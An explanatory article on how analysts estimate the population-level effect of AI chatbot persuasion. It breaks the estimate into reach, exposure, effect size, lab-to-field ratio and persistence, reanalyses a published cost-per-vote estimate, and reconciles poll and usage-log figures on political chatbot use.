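# Uncertainty in estimates of how far AI persuasion shifts a population

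## What these estimates multiply together

An estimate of AI's population impact is a figure for how far AI systems shift the opinions or votes of a whole population, such as the adults of a country. The systems are mostly chatbots, but the same arithmetic applies to AI-written posts, adverts and text messages. Nobody can observe the shift directly, because it is the difference between the population as it is and as it would have been without the AI persuasion. Analysts therefore usually measure or guess several parts separately and multiply them, which gives a product estimate. For example, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used multiplication to estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 for each vote it won. The best-known calculation of this kind is the Drake equation, which multiplies astronomical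 and biological factors to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy humans could detect.

### Why persuasion needs a chain

Persuasion experiments measure the effect of a conversation that researchers have arranged. The researchers recruit and pay people online, randomly assign some to talk with a persuasive chatbot, and then compare their opinions with those of a control group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

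This design, forced exposure, cleanly measures how much the conversation moves someone who has it, but not how many people would have it without being paid. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which covers an earlier set of such experiments, treats people's willingness to have these conversations as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, since the long, information-dense ones that work best are also demanding to sit through.

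Political scientists drew this distinction long before chatbots. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller split opinion change into two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. He defined receiving a message as both being exposed to it and comprehending it, and held that people receive more messages about an issue the more they engage with it (quoted in Magazinnik, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*). In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller credited the idea to studies that were already a decade or more old in 1992. He still defended the core of the model but withdrew a good deal of what he had built around it.

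These estimates multiply the share of people who receive a message by its average effect on them. If one person in fifty receives a message, and it moves those people by ten points, the population average moves by 0.2 points. A weak message that many people see can therefore shift the population average more than a strong one that few see.

CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts...* describes a case from outside AI. Researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania used surveys to measure how headlines changed people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, then combined those effects with Facebook view counts for 13,206 links. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced intention more per view, but made up only 0.3% of views. The researchers estimated that flagged links lowered intention by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical links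 lowered it by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. Both figures are also estimates made by multiplication, so the 46-fold ratio should be treated with some caution, but the gap in views (8.7 million against hundreds of millions) was counted directly. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that exposure could also matter more than persuasiveness for AI, because exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure.

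### The formula and its denominators

Split receiving into two factors, add corrections for the artificial setting and for fading, and the chain reads:

population impact = reach × exposure × conditional effect × lab-to-field ratio × persistence

The table defines each factor and shows its value in an invented example with a population of 10 million adults. The values are round numbers to make the arithmetic easy.

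| Factor | What it measures | Invented value | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of the population that uses the channel, or sees it | 40% | 4,000,000 people |
| Exposure | Share of those people who receive persuasive content and attend to it | 5% | 200,000 people |
| Conditional effect | Average change among those who receive it, in percentage points | 10 points | 20,000 net changes of side |
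| Lab-to-field ratio | Effect in ordinary life divided by effect in an experiment that required attention (no unit) | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Persistence | Share of the initial effect that remains on the date that matters, such as election day | 0.4 | 4,000 |

The estimate is 0.40 × 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 percentage points, or 4,000 people in a population of 10 million.

People often get the denominators wrong, because each factor has to describe only what remains after the previous one. Suppose a survey finds that 2% of all adults had a persuasive political conversation with a chatbot last month. That 2% already accounts for reach, so multiplying it by the 40% reach figure makes the estimate two and a half times too small. Inattention can be double-counted in a similar way. Exposure, as defined here, includes attending to the content. But if the lab-to-field ratio compares an advert watched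 under instruction with one that plays while the viewer does something else, the ratio already includes a discount for inattention, and exposure should then count everyone the advert played in front of.

The conditional effect causes more trouble, because researchers report it against different bases. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, use a persuasion rate: the percentage who change their behaviour among people who receive a message and did not already agree with it. With T for the treatment group and C for the control group, their formula is

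f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

where y is the share of a group that adopts the behaviour, e is the share that receives the message, and y0 is the share that would have adopted the behaviour with no message at all. Their example is a mailing that urges people to vote. Turnout in the treatment group rises by 1 percentage point, only 10% of that group receives the mailer, and 80% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

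The same mailing has a population impact of 1 point, a conditional effect of 10 points and a persuasion rate of 50%, and all three figures are correct. An analyst who takes the persuasion rate from a literature review and multiplies by it instead of the conditional effect will get an estimate five times too large.

Experimenters also divide by exposure to estimate a conditional effect when they cannot make everyone have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, assignment to the persuasive assistant raised the share of participants who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on people who had such a conversation is about twice the effect of assignment.

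### Units and intervals

A rise in support from 40% to 44% is a rise of 4 percentage points, or of 10 percent. Nearly all the literature uses percentage points, though not always for the same quantity. Chen and colleagues recode some of their survey answers so that each person either supports a policy or does not, which makes one point equal to one person in a hundred. This is a net figure, so a 10-point rise could mean that 10 people in a hundred started supporting the policy, or that 15 started and 5 stopped. Hackenburg and colleagues also use percentage points, but for the change in average agreement on a 0–100 scale, where a one-point rise could mean that everyone shifted slightly and nobody changed sides. The head-counts in the table make sense only for changes in the share of supporters.

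Other researchers report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely opinions differ from person to person, and dividing an effect by it allows comparison between questions with different answer scales. Converting the result back to points requires knowing the standard deviation. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 3 points on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation is 30. It is 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, where the standard deviation is 50 points.

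Any such number from a sample has a standard error, the typical amount by which the estimate would vary from one random sample to the next. For one group of participants, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports an effect of 0.099 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.035. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 0.03 to 0.17. If researchers repeated the study many times on fresh samples and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An estimate quoted without a range is called a point estimate.

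Small effects have intervals that are wide relative to the estimate, and the uncertainty of a product depends on the relative widths of its factors' intervals. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.3. This gives a persistence factor of about one seventh. Dividing the ends of the interval by 12.9 gives a range of 3% to 26%, which is eightfold even when 12.9 is treated as exact.

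### Opinions, votes and election results

In the invented example, 4,000 more people hold an opinion on election day than would have held it otherwise. This would add fewer than 4,000 votes, because some of these people will stay at home and some will vote on other grounds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) gives evidence that changes in opinion do not reliably predict changes in action. Conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but across the models and strategies tested, the effect on support for a petition was uncorrelated with the effect on signing it. Citing work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, Zaller makes a related concession about his own model, that party leaders can get their followers to adopt a position on an issue, but the followers then give it little weight when choosing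 whom to vote for.

Even so, suppose that 60% of the 10 million vote, that those who changed their minds turn out at the same rate, and that each of them switches from one of two candidates to the other. Then 2,400 votes switch, and the gap between the candidates moves by 4,800, since each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. With 6 million votes cast, that is 0.08 percentage points. The winner changes only if the race would have been closer than that and the switches went to the trailing candidate. The number of switched votes therefore doesn't settle whether AI would change who wins, which depends mostly on how close the contest already was. The count also omits any voters the opposing campaign's own chatbots might win back.

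### Where the errors come from

Sampling error arises because researchers measure only some people. An ordinary confidence interval covers only this error, which shrinks as samples grow.

Applying an estimate from one setting to another adds error that larger samples don't reduce. The interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points above describes paid online participants who chose to take part, many of them in several sessions, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently. Adding ten thousand similar participants would narrow the interval only for that type of participant. The issue, country or chatbot may also differ. The lab-to-field ratio is meant to correct for part of this gap, but the ratio also has to be estimated.

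The chain can also have the wrong form, so that even perfect values for every factor would give a wrong product. A factor may be missing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion. In their results, professional canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more than that. If a chatbot conversation replaces a canvasser's conversation for the same cause, it adds 5.9 points, but the chain would count nearly 13. A route of influence may also be missing. Someone who never opens a chatbot can still hear its arguments from a friend who did, but the chain counts the effect on that person as zero.

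Dependence between factors is harder to spot. Suppose half of the people reached follow politics closely. Of these, 9% have the persuasive conversation, and it moves them by 4 points. Of the other half, only 1% have it, and it moves them by 16 points. An experiment that assigned the conversation to everyone would find an average effect of 10 points, and multiplying that by the average exposure of 5% gives a shift of 0.5 points. The true average shift is only 0.26 points, because most of the conversations go to the people they move least.

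Zaller's model gives a reason to expect this pattern. Politically aware people receive more messages, and they are also better at recognising and resisting the ones that clash with their values. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both claims on Canada's 1988 election, which turned on a free-trade agreement with the United States. Reception rose with awareness, as Zaller predicted. Of the most aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But resistance did not rise with awareness, since among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no more likely to judge the agreement by their existing values. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when an issue dominates a campaign, anyone who receives the messages can connect them to their own values. A private chatbot conversation about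 an obscure ballot measure is a very different setting, so the strength of the dependence in AI persuasion remains an open question.

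## Published estimates and the assumptions inside them

The estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote won rests on two survey experiments, three small trials of ways to recruit people, and a questionnaire that 12 experts filled in. Chen and colleagues released the work as a preprint in May 2025 and published it in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026. They report almost every input, so anyone can change one and recalculate the estimate.

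The published version differs little from the preprint. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises it and gives the range as $48 to $75, still compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. The summary also gives 5,150 participants for the first experiment. The preprint's text gives 5,198, but its four group sizes add up to 5,150, so the larger number is probably an error.

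### Two experiments

In December 2024 the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked mainly whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge state residents. One randomly chosen group watched an unrelated video. Another watched a teacher talk for three minutes about students of his who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers picked this video because it had worked especially well in an earlier study. Two more groups chatted with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified itself as an AI to one group and posed as Nicole, a schoolteacher from El Paso, to the other. The researchers told it to use simple language, keep each reply under 60 words, show that it was listening, and rebut common objections. A typical participant in these chats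 took four turns and typed about 100 words.

The chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by 15.5 percentage points immediately afterwards, and the video raised it by 15.7. About two thirds of the participants answered again five weeks later, when the effects had fallen to 6.9 and 7.0 points. Posing as a teacher made no detectable difference.

Campaigns rarely run three-minute adverts, so in March 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment, with 5,267 people and real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. They also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and added two issues. The chatbot moved people by 20.3 points on tuition, 12.5 points against a $15 minimum wage, and 6.0 points in favour of letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as. The adverts moved them by 19.1, 9.7 and 9.8 points on the same issues. Pooled across the issues, the two effects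 were within 0.1 points of each other, though the adverts did slightly better on the full five-point answer scale. The researchers did not follow up with these participants, so the lasting effect used in the costing comes from the first experiment, which covered only immigration.

The finding that chatbots and adverts persuade equally well is now out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four later models with a campaign advert on the tuition question. The chatbots moved people by 20.3 points on average and the advert by 13.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also moved people by 20.3 points a few months earlier, so the gap opened because the advert's effect fell from 19.1 points in the earlier experiment. That drop is larger than sampling error would usually produce, and the sample, the date or the advert itself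 may explain it. Using the new result in the costing would make the video more expensive rather than the chatbot cheaper.

### From a conversation to a price

A cost per vote is the cost of a conversation divided by its remaining effect on support. If a conversation costs $1, and support is still 5 percentage points higher on the date that matters among people who had one, each extra supporter costs $20. Chen and colleagues call these extra supporters votes, although their surveys measured support for a policy and not how anyone voted.

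They use 5 points for the lasting effect. That is close to the average for the tuition question and two related ones about government help for immigrant students, but lower than the 6.9 points they measured on the tuition question alone. Using 6.9 points would lower every price in the study by more than a quarter.

The next input is the price of a conversation. To measure it, the researchers spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. The adverts reached 14,523 accounts and brought 650 clicks, but only 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68. Dividing that by 0.05 gives $74 per vote.

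A follow-up advert that offered a $1 gift card cost $96.35, plus $168 in gift cards, and 248 people opened the chat. In 59% of these chats the person typed nothing, so the only text was the chatbot's opening line, which contained no persuasive content. The other 102 people typed at least once and cost $2.64 each, or $53 per vote. Recruiting through Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per vote.

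Few people can be recruited at these prices. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, which caps that method at 5,500 votes, or 5% of those users. For Meta, the researchers extrapolated from the gift-card advert. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 typed at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw the same advert and responded at the same rate, about 1.15 million would have a conversation. The same 5% rate would then yield 57,000 votes.

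In the terms of the chain, reach is about half of American adults, exposure is 0.9%, the conditional effect and persistence together come to 5 percentage points, and the lab-to-field ratio is 1. Multiplying these gives a population impact of 0.022 percentage points across all adults.

Some inputs change between steps of the calculation. The $53 is based on everyone who typed once, while the 57,000 votes are based only on those who typed twice. On the stricter count, the gift-card advert costs about $73 per vote, and the campaign to 130 million people would cost a little over $4 million. The researchers also extrapolated from the more successful of their two Meta adverts. The one without a gift card led to conversations with 0.4% of the accounts it reached, which would give about 25,000 votes. They acknowledge that 57,000 may be an upper limit, because a university ran the adverts and people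 respond more readily to universities than to other senders.

The $100 for the video comes from a shorter calculation. Political practitioners told the researchers that non-skippable YouTube adverts had recently cost about $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. The researchers assumed that such an advert has 1% of the effect measured in the experiment, which reduces the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. Dividing 5 cents by 0.0005 gives $100.

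### What the range covers

Chen and colleagues' prices range from $48 to $74 because they compared three ways of recruiting people and held every other input at a single value. They describe the figures as the result of simulations, but they calculated each price once from fixed inputs instead of drawing inputs at random, as a Monte Carlo simulation would.

Sampling error in the lasting effect alone would give a wider range. The five-week effect on the tuition question has a standard error of 1.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8 to 10.0 points. A vote won through the Meta advert without a gift card costs $98 at the low end of that interval and $37 at the high end. The count of 55 conversations is also uncertain. A repeat of the same advert could easily have produced 45 or 65, for a cost of $90 or $62 per vote.

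The choice of issue matters more than either. The second experiment's immediate effects ranged from 6.0 to 20.3 points, and the cost estimate uses the issue where the chatbot did best. If the 6.0-point effect on the transgender question faded at the rate the researchers assume for immigration, from 13 points to 5, about 2.3 points would remain and a vote would cost around $160. The study did not test whether effects on different issues fade at the same rate. Five weeks may also be the wrong interval for a given election, and extrapolating to another date adds error.

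All of these are small compared with the lab-to-field ratio. To estimate that ratio for the video, the researchers invited 17 academics and campaign practitioners who work with survey experiments, and 12 replied. The researchers told them that a video had moved opinion by 16 points immediately after people watched it in a survey, and asked what percentage of that effect would remain one day after viewing if the video ran as a non-skippable YouTube advert in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

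Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer for the video. For the chatbot they used 100%, which assumes that a conversation someone starts from a Facebook advert works as well as one in a paid survey. The table shows how their figures change with the ratio. The price columns use the practitioners' price for the video and, for the chatbot, the price of the Meta advert without a gift card.

| Lab-to-field ratio | Video: cost per vote | Chatbot: cost per vote | Chatbot votes if 130 million see the gift-card advert |
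|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $74 | 57,000 |
| 60% (highest expert) | $1.67 | $123 | 34,000 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $526 | 8,000 |
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $7,360 | 570 |

The published comparison uses the video's price from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top. Within any one row, the chatbot costs about 74 times as much as the video, which is the price of a conversation ($3.68) divided by the price of a showing (5 cents). The two had the same effect in the experiment, so the comparison depends only on the prices and the ratios. With the cheaper recruitment methods, the chatbot costs 53 or 48 times as much.

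The chatbot is therefore cheaper than the video only if its lab-to-field ratio is at least 48 times the video's. If the chatbot keeps its full effect outside the laboratory, it is cheaper only if the video keeps less than about 2% of its own. If the video keeps 14%, the median expert's estimate, the chatbot's effect would have to be almost seven times as large in ordinary life as in the experiment to break even, assuming the cheapest recruitment method.

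The price of the video alone can also reverse the ranking. Google's figures put non-skippable adverts at $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings, compared with the practitioners' $50. At Google's prices, a vote costs between $5 and $16 even if the advert keeps only 1% of its effect, which is well below the chatbot's lowest cost per vote. The practitioners' figure may well be more realistic for the last weeks of an American election, when campaigns bid against each other for the same slots, but it is less obviously right for other times and places.

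The study's other main conclusion, that conventional persuasion is much easier to scale up, depends on the same ratio but in the opposite direction. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million people, which yields 21,000 votes at a ratio of 1%. Showing the gift-card advert to the same number of people would yield about 19,000 by the researchers' own method, so at 1% the video has hardly any advantage in votes per person reached. At 14% the video would win 294,000 votes and be far easier to scale, but it would also be far cheaper than the chatbot, so no single value of the ratio strongly supports both conclusions.

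The calculation also has a smaller problem in how it uses the experts' answers. The experts estimated the effect one day after viewing as a share of the immediate effect, so a careful expert would have allowed for a day of fading. Chen and colleagues then apply the answer to an effect that has already faded for five weeks, which counts the first day's fading twice. This overstates the price of the video, though it probably affects the price much less than the choice between 1% and 14% does.

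### A bound that readers quote as an estimate

Chen and colleagues reasonably defend the costing as a "bounding exercise". They say they picked the lowest ratio because field experiments on campaigning often find minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades people. The low ratio, the high advert price and the undiscounted chatbot all favour the chatbot. Even so, it is at best about twice as cheap as an ordinary advert, and the researchers conclude that chatbots do not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods. A more moderate version of any of these assumptions would make the chatbot look worse and strengthen that conclusion.

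They also acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the participants in their experiments may be easier to persuade than the typical American, or more willing to engage with a chatbot. The chat transcripts support this, since people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through the Meta adverts. The researchers therefore say they could be overstating the chatbot's efficacy. Hedrih would also lower the estimate because participants knew that the chatbot was part of a scientific study, which may have made it seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

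It also makes sense for the chatbot to have a higher ratio than the video. Someone can look away while an advert plays, and the campaign still pays for the showing. Someone who types replies to a chatbot is giving it at least some attention, and people who aren't interested mostly never start, so the cost per conversation already accounts for them. A ratio near 100% is quite defensible for Prolific, because a campaign that paid people there to chat would be repeating the experiment almost exactly. That makes $48 the best supported of the three prices, but it applies to a pool of 110,000 people. On Meta, a single typed message counts as a full conversation with the full 5-point effect, so the true ratio there must be lower than 100%, and nobody has measured how much lower.

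The figures hold up fairly well as a limit on how much cheaper a chatbot campaign could be with the models and prices of early 2025. They don't hold up as a best guess, though they could easily be read as one in the preprint's abstract, where the researchers "estimate" a cost of $48 to $74 against $100 without mentioning a bound or the different ratios. Hedrih repeats the comparison in the same form, as does Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, and many readers will see the numbers only there. Simon cites them to show that persuasion is now, at least in theory, "dirt cheap", although he goes on to argue that getting people's attention is the hard part.

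### Borrowed and missing factors

An older calculation fills in a missing step differently, by assuming how many readings each share produced. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, published in 2017, the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow asked whether false news stories could have decided the 2016 American presidential election. They collected false stories that had been shared on Facebook about 38 million times. Assuming about 20 readings per share, they arrived at 760 million readings, or roughly three for every American adult.

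"Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election" (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) had no measurement of how much a false story changes votes, so it used an estimate for television adverts instead. Earlier research had found that one additional campaign advert shifts vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a false story is about as persuasive as an advert, a few stories per adult would shift vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point, far less than Donald Trump's margin in the states that decided the election.

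Allcott and Gentzkow openly assume that a false story is as persuasive as an advert, and their whole result depends on this. A false story might persuade less because many readers don't believe it, or more because it makes a startling new claim. The estimate scales with persuasiveness, so if a story were ten times as persuasive as an advert, the estimated impact would rise to tenths of a point. Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points. The calculation makes a decisive effect look unlikely, but a confidence interval around the advert's 0.02 points would not account for the possibility that false stories and adverts differ in persuasiveness.

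Other estimates leave out a factor. In December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published a calculation that an AI could hold conversations with all 174 million registered voters in the United States for less than $1 million, or under 0.6 cents per voter. That is the price of the computing. Treating it as the price of a persuasion campaign implicitly sets exposure to 1, because it assumes that every voter agrees to talk.

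Chen and colleagues' trials give an idea of what this leaves out. In their Meta campaign without gift cards, each conversation cost $3.68, of which running the model accounted for 5 cents, or a little over 1%, so cheaper models would barely reduce the total. At $3.68 each, 174 million conversations would cost about $640 million. Even this is too optimistic, since it assumes that the campaign could keep finding willing people at the same price. If 0.9% of voters responded, as with the gift-card advert, there would be only about 1.5 million conversations.

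*Tailored Truths* (2025), a paper on personalised AI persuasion, makes a similar calculation on a smaller scale. It estimates that debating everyone in a town of 50,000 people would cost around $50, "assuming they're all approachable online". The paper does state its assumption, but being approachable online means only that a chatbot can contact a person, who may still ignore it. The 14,523 accounts that saw the first Meta advert were all approachable in this sense, and 55 of them produced a conversation.

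A company that already runs a popular chatbot would not need to buy adverts, so its cost of reaching people could be close to zero. But it would still have trouble exposing them to persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a later field experiment that Kalla co-wrote, found that opportunities for persuasion seldom arose in ordinary use.

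## Usage records: how many people are reached and exposed

Surveys give a fairly usable figure for reach. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using AI chatbots. Exposure is much harder to estimate. Pollsters ask people whether they use chatbots for politics, while AI companies count conversations in their logs. The results range from 44% of adults to one conversation in ten thousand.

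### What people tell pollsters

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026. In that poll, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterms.

Other polls from the same year gave quite different figures. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May survey by Change Research of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters. Only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for discussions with friends, family or colleagues. Verasight asked 1,000 adults in March about politics more generally. *Views on AI in elections* reports that about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics,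 which leaves up to 44% who sometimes do.

Verasight's margin of error is 3.4 points, so sampling error can't explain the gap between 15% and 44%. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about tariffs is using it for politics, but not to learn about a candidate. Change Research asked about intentions, and AP-NORC combined people who had already used AI with people who only planned to. The samples may differ too. If half of adults use chatbots, 44% of adults would be nearly nine in ten chatbot users, which is hard to believe. Either Verasight's sample included too many chatbot users, or many respondents counted very occasional use.

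A British survey shows how much the denominator matters. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people about the week before the 2024 general election. As many as 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked AI for political information relevant to their vote. The 13% already accounts for how many voters use chatbots, so only the 32% needs to be multiplied by reach. AP-NORC's 21% is also a share of all adults, and would be about 42% of American chatbot users.

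### What the logs count

Usage logs don't depend on people's memories or intentions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations from one week in September on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) adds that the sample was random and that 0.01% is the upper end of a 95% interval, so the best estimate is lower, at fewer than 25 conversations in the sample.

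Sampling error hardly affects the 0.51%, which represents about 1,275 conversations and has an interval of roughly 0.48% to 0.54%. The definition of a political conversation matters far more. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses the Anthropic Economic Index, a public dataset of aggregated Claude usage, and puts politics at about 0.5% of US conversations in April and May 2026. That is less than a tenth of the 5.75% in the September analysis, although both figures describe the same company's users within half a year. The index counts conversations that are primarily about "politics and public record", while the September analysis counted any that touched on politics, including requests for help with government services.

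The political share of usage also depends on the date. In eight states that held primaries in May, it rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5%, while it barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. The rise was much larger for the general election. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* gives Anthropic's figure for the 2024 cycle as just over 1% of usage in the weeks before the vote, though that includes use through other companies' software. An estimate based on September data misses the rise just before the vote, when any effect on people's views has the least time to fade.

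Claude's users may not resemble those of other chatbots. The most common requests to Claude in the United States concern business and schoolwork, whereas OpenAI reported in 2025 that more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) provides a rough comparison with ChatGPT, based on a classification of 4.3 million publicly available conversations. About 3.2 million come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT services whose users agreed to publication. Politics appeared in 3.3% of these, and elections and voting made up 4.8% of the political ones, or about 0.16% of the total. A lower share than Claude's just before an American election is to be expected, because WildChat covers the whole world from April 2023 to July 2025. The way a dataset is collected can also strongly affect the estimate, since politics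 appeared in 18.7% of the conversations that people chose to publish through share links.

### Classifier error

Both analyses rely on software to sort the conversations, and its mistakes do most damage to rare categories. Suppose a share p of conversations is really about elections. The classifier catches a fraction r of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of all the others. The measured share is then

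measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If r is 0.92 and the classifier never raises a false alarm, a measured share of 0.51% means a true share of 0.55%. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.25% of irrelevant conversations, the true share is 0.28%, so the measured share is nearly double the true one. For requests for a voting recommendation, one false alarm per ten thousand conversations would account for the entire measured share of 0.01%.

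Zu checked the classifier against 3,000 hand-coded messages. It caught 92% of the political messages, and 77% of the messages it flagged were political. The 77% figure doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because political messages made up 43% of the hand-coded set but are much rarer in ordinary use, which leaves far more nonpolitical messages that could be flagged by mistake. For a rare category, the useful test is to check a random sample of the messages the classifier flagged in the full logs.

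### From conversations to people

Exposure is a share of people, so calculating it from the share of conversations that are political requires knowing how many conversations each user has and how the political ones are spread among users. OpenAI's totals allow a guess at the number of conversations per user. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 110 per person per month. If each conversation includes three or four of those messages, the average user has about 30 conversations a month.

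Suppose every conversation has the same 0.51% chance of being about an election, whoever starts it. The chance that a user with 30 conversations has at least one about an election is

1 − (1 − 0.0051)³⁰ ≈ 0.14

so about 14% of users have one in a given month. Now suppose that a few users talk to the chatbot about nothing but elections and everyone else never mentions them. The users involved are then only 0.51% of the total. A log figure with a sampling error of about one twentieth is therefore compatible with a nearly thirtyfold range of exposure.

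Between these extremes, the share of users who have election conversations is 15.3% (30 × 0.51%) divided by the average number of such conversations among those users. The table shows the same calculation for all three of Anthropic's categories.

| Conversations about | Share of conversations | Users involved, if spread evenly | Users involved, if each has five | Users involved, if they discuss nothing else |
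|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | 83% | 35% | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 14% | 3% | 0.51% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

These figures cover one month. Over three months, election use would involve 37% of users if it were spread evenly. If half of adults use chatbots, and users of other chatbots behave like Claude's, that is about 18% of adults, which is close to AP-NORC's 21%. So the poll and the log can both be accurate, but only if many users each took a small interest in the election, or if the surge before Election Day brought in many new users.

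Full concentration would involve about 0.26% of adults, however long the period. Every poll puts the share far higher. Even if three quarters of the people who told AP-NORC that they had used AI, or planned to, never did so, the remaining 5% of adults would still be too many for full concentration. The poll is therefore some evidence against the bottom of the range, but it does little to help choose between, say, 3% and 14% of users per month.

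### Heavy users

Online exposure is often concentrated among a small share of users. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter...*, Eady and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of about 1,500 Americans to their Twitter accounts and worked out how many posts from Russia's covert campaign in the 2016 election could have appeared in each person's feed. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposures. Exposure was heaviest among people who strongly identified as Republicans. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

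Suppose chatbot conversations about elections are just as concentrated. Every 100,000 users would have 3 million conversations a month, 15,300 of them about elections. The top 1,000 users would have 70% of the election conversations, or almost 11 each. The remaining 4,600 would involve about 4,500 people if they were spread evenly over everyone else. In total, 5.5% of users would have at least one election conversation, and about four fifths of those users would have exactly one. If all the election conversations were spread evenly over all users, 14% would have at least one.

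Twitter users saw the Russian posts because of whom they and others followed or shared, while chatbot users mostly bring up politics themselves, so exposure to chatbot persuasion could be more or less concentrated than exposure to those posts. On the platform built for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the assistant raised its assigned topic in 3.4% of conversations and reached 60% of users. An even spread would have reached about 90%, which hints that exposure was concentrated among fewer users.

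How much concentration matters depends on whether repeated conversations keep changing a person's views. If a tenth conversation moved someone as far as the first, the population average would depend only on the total number of conversations. If only the first conversation has any effect, population impact is proportional to the number of users, and the whole thirtyfold range carries over into the estimate. The truth is probably in between, since a person who has already changed sides can't do so again. Concentration distorts the estimate further if the people who talk most about politics are also the hardest to move.

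### Talking about politics without being persuaded

A user who asks Claude when the polls close has a conversation about voting but hears no argument for either side. Most political use is practical in this way. In Zu's data, 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and only 9% expressed an opinion or argued. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Since 0.5% of conversations were about politics, that is 0.015% of all conversations, or about one in 7,000. This is the same order of magnitude as the September figure for voting recommendations, even though it includes advice on any political matter.

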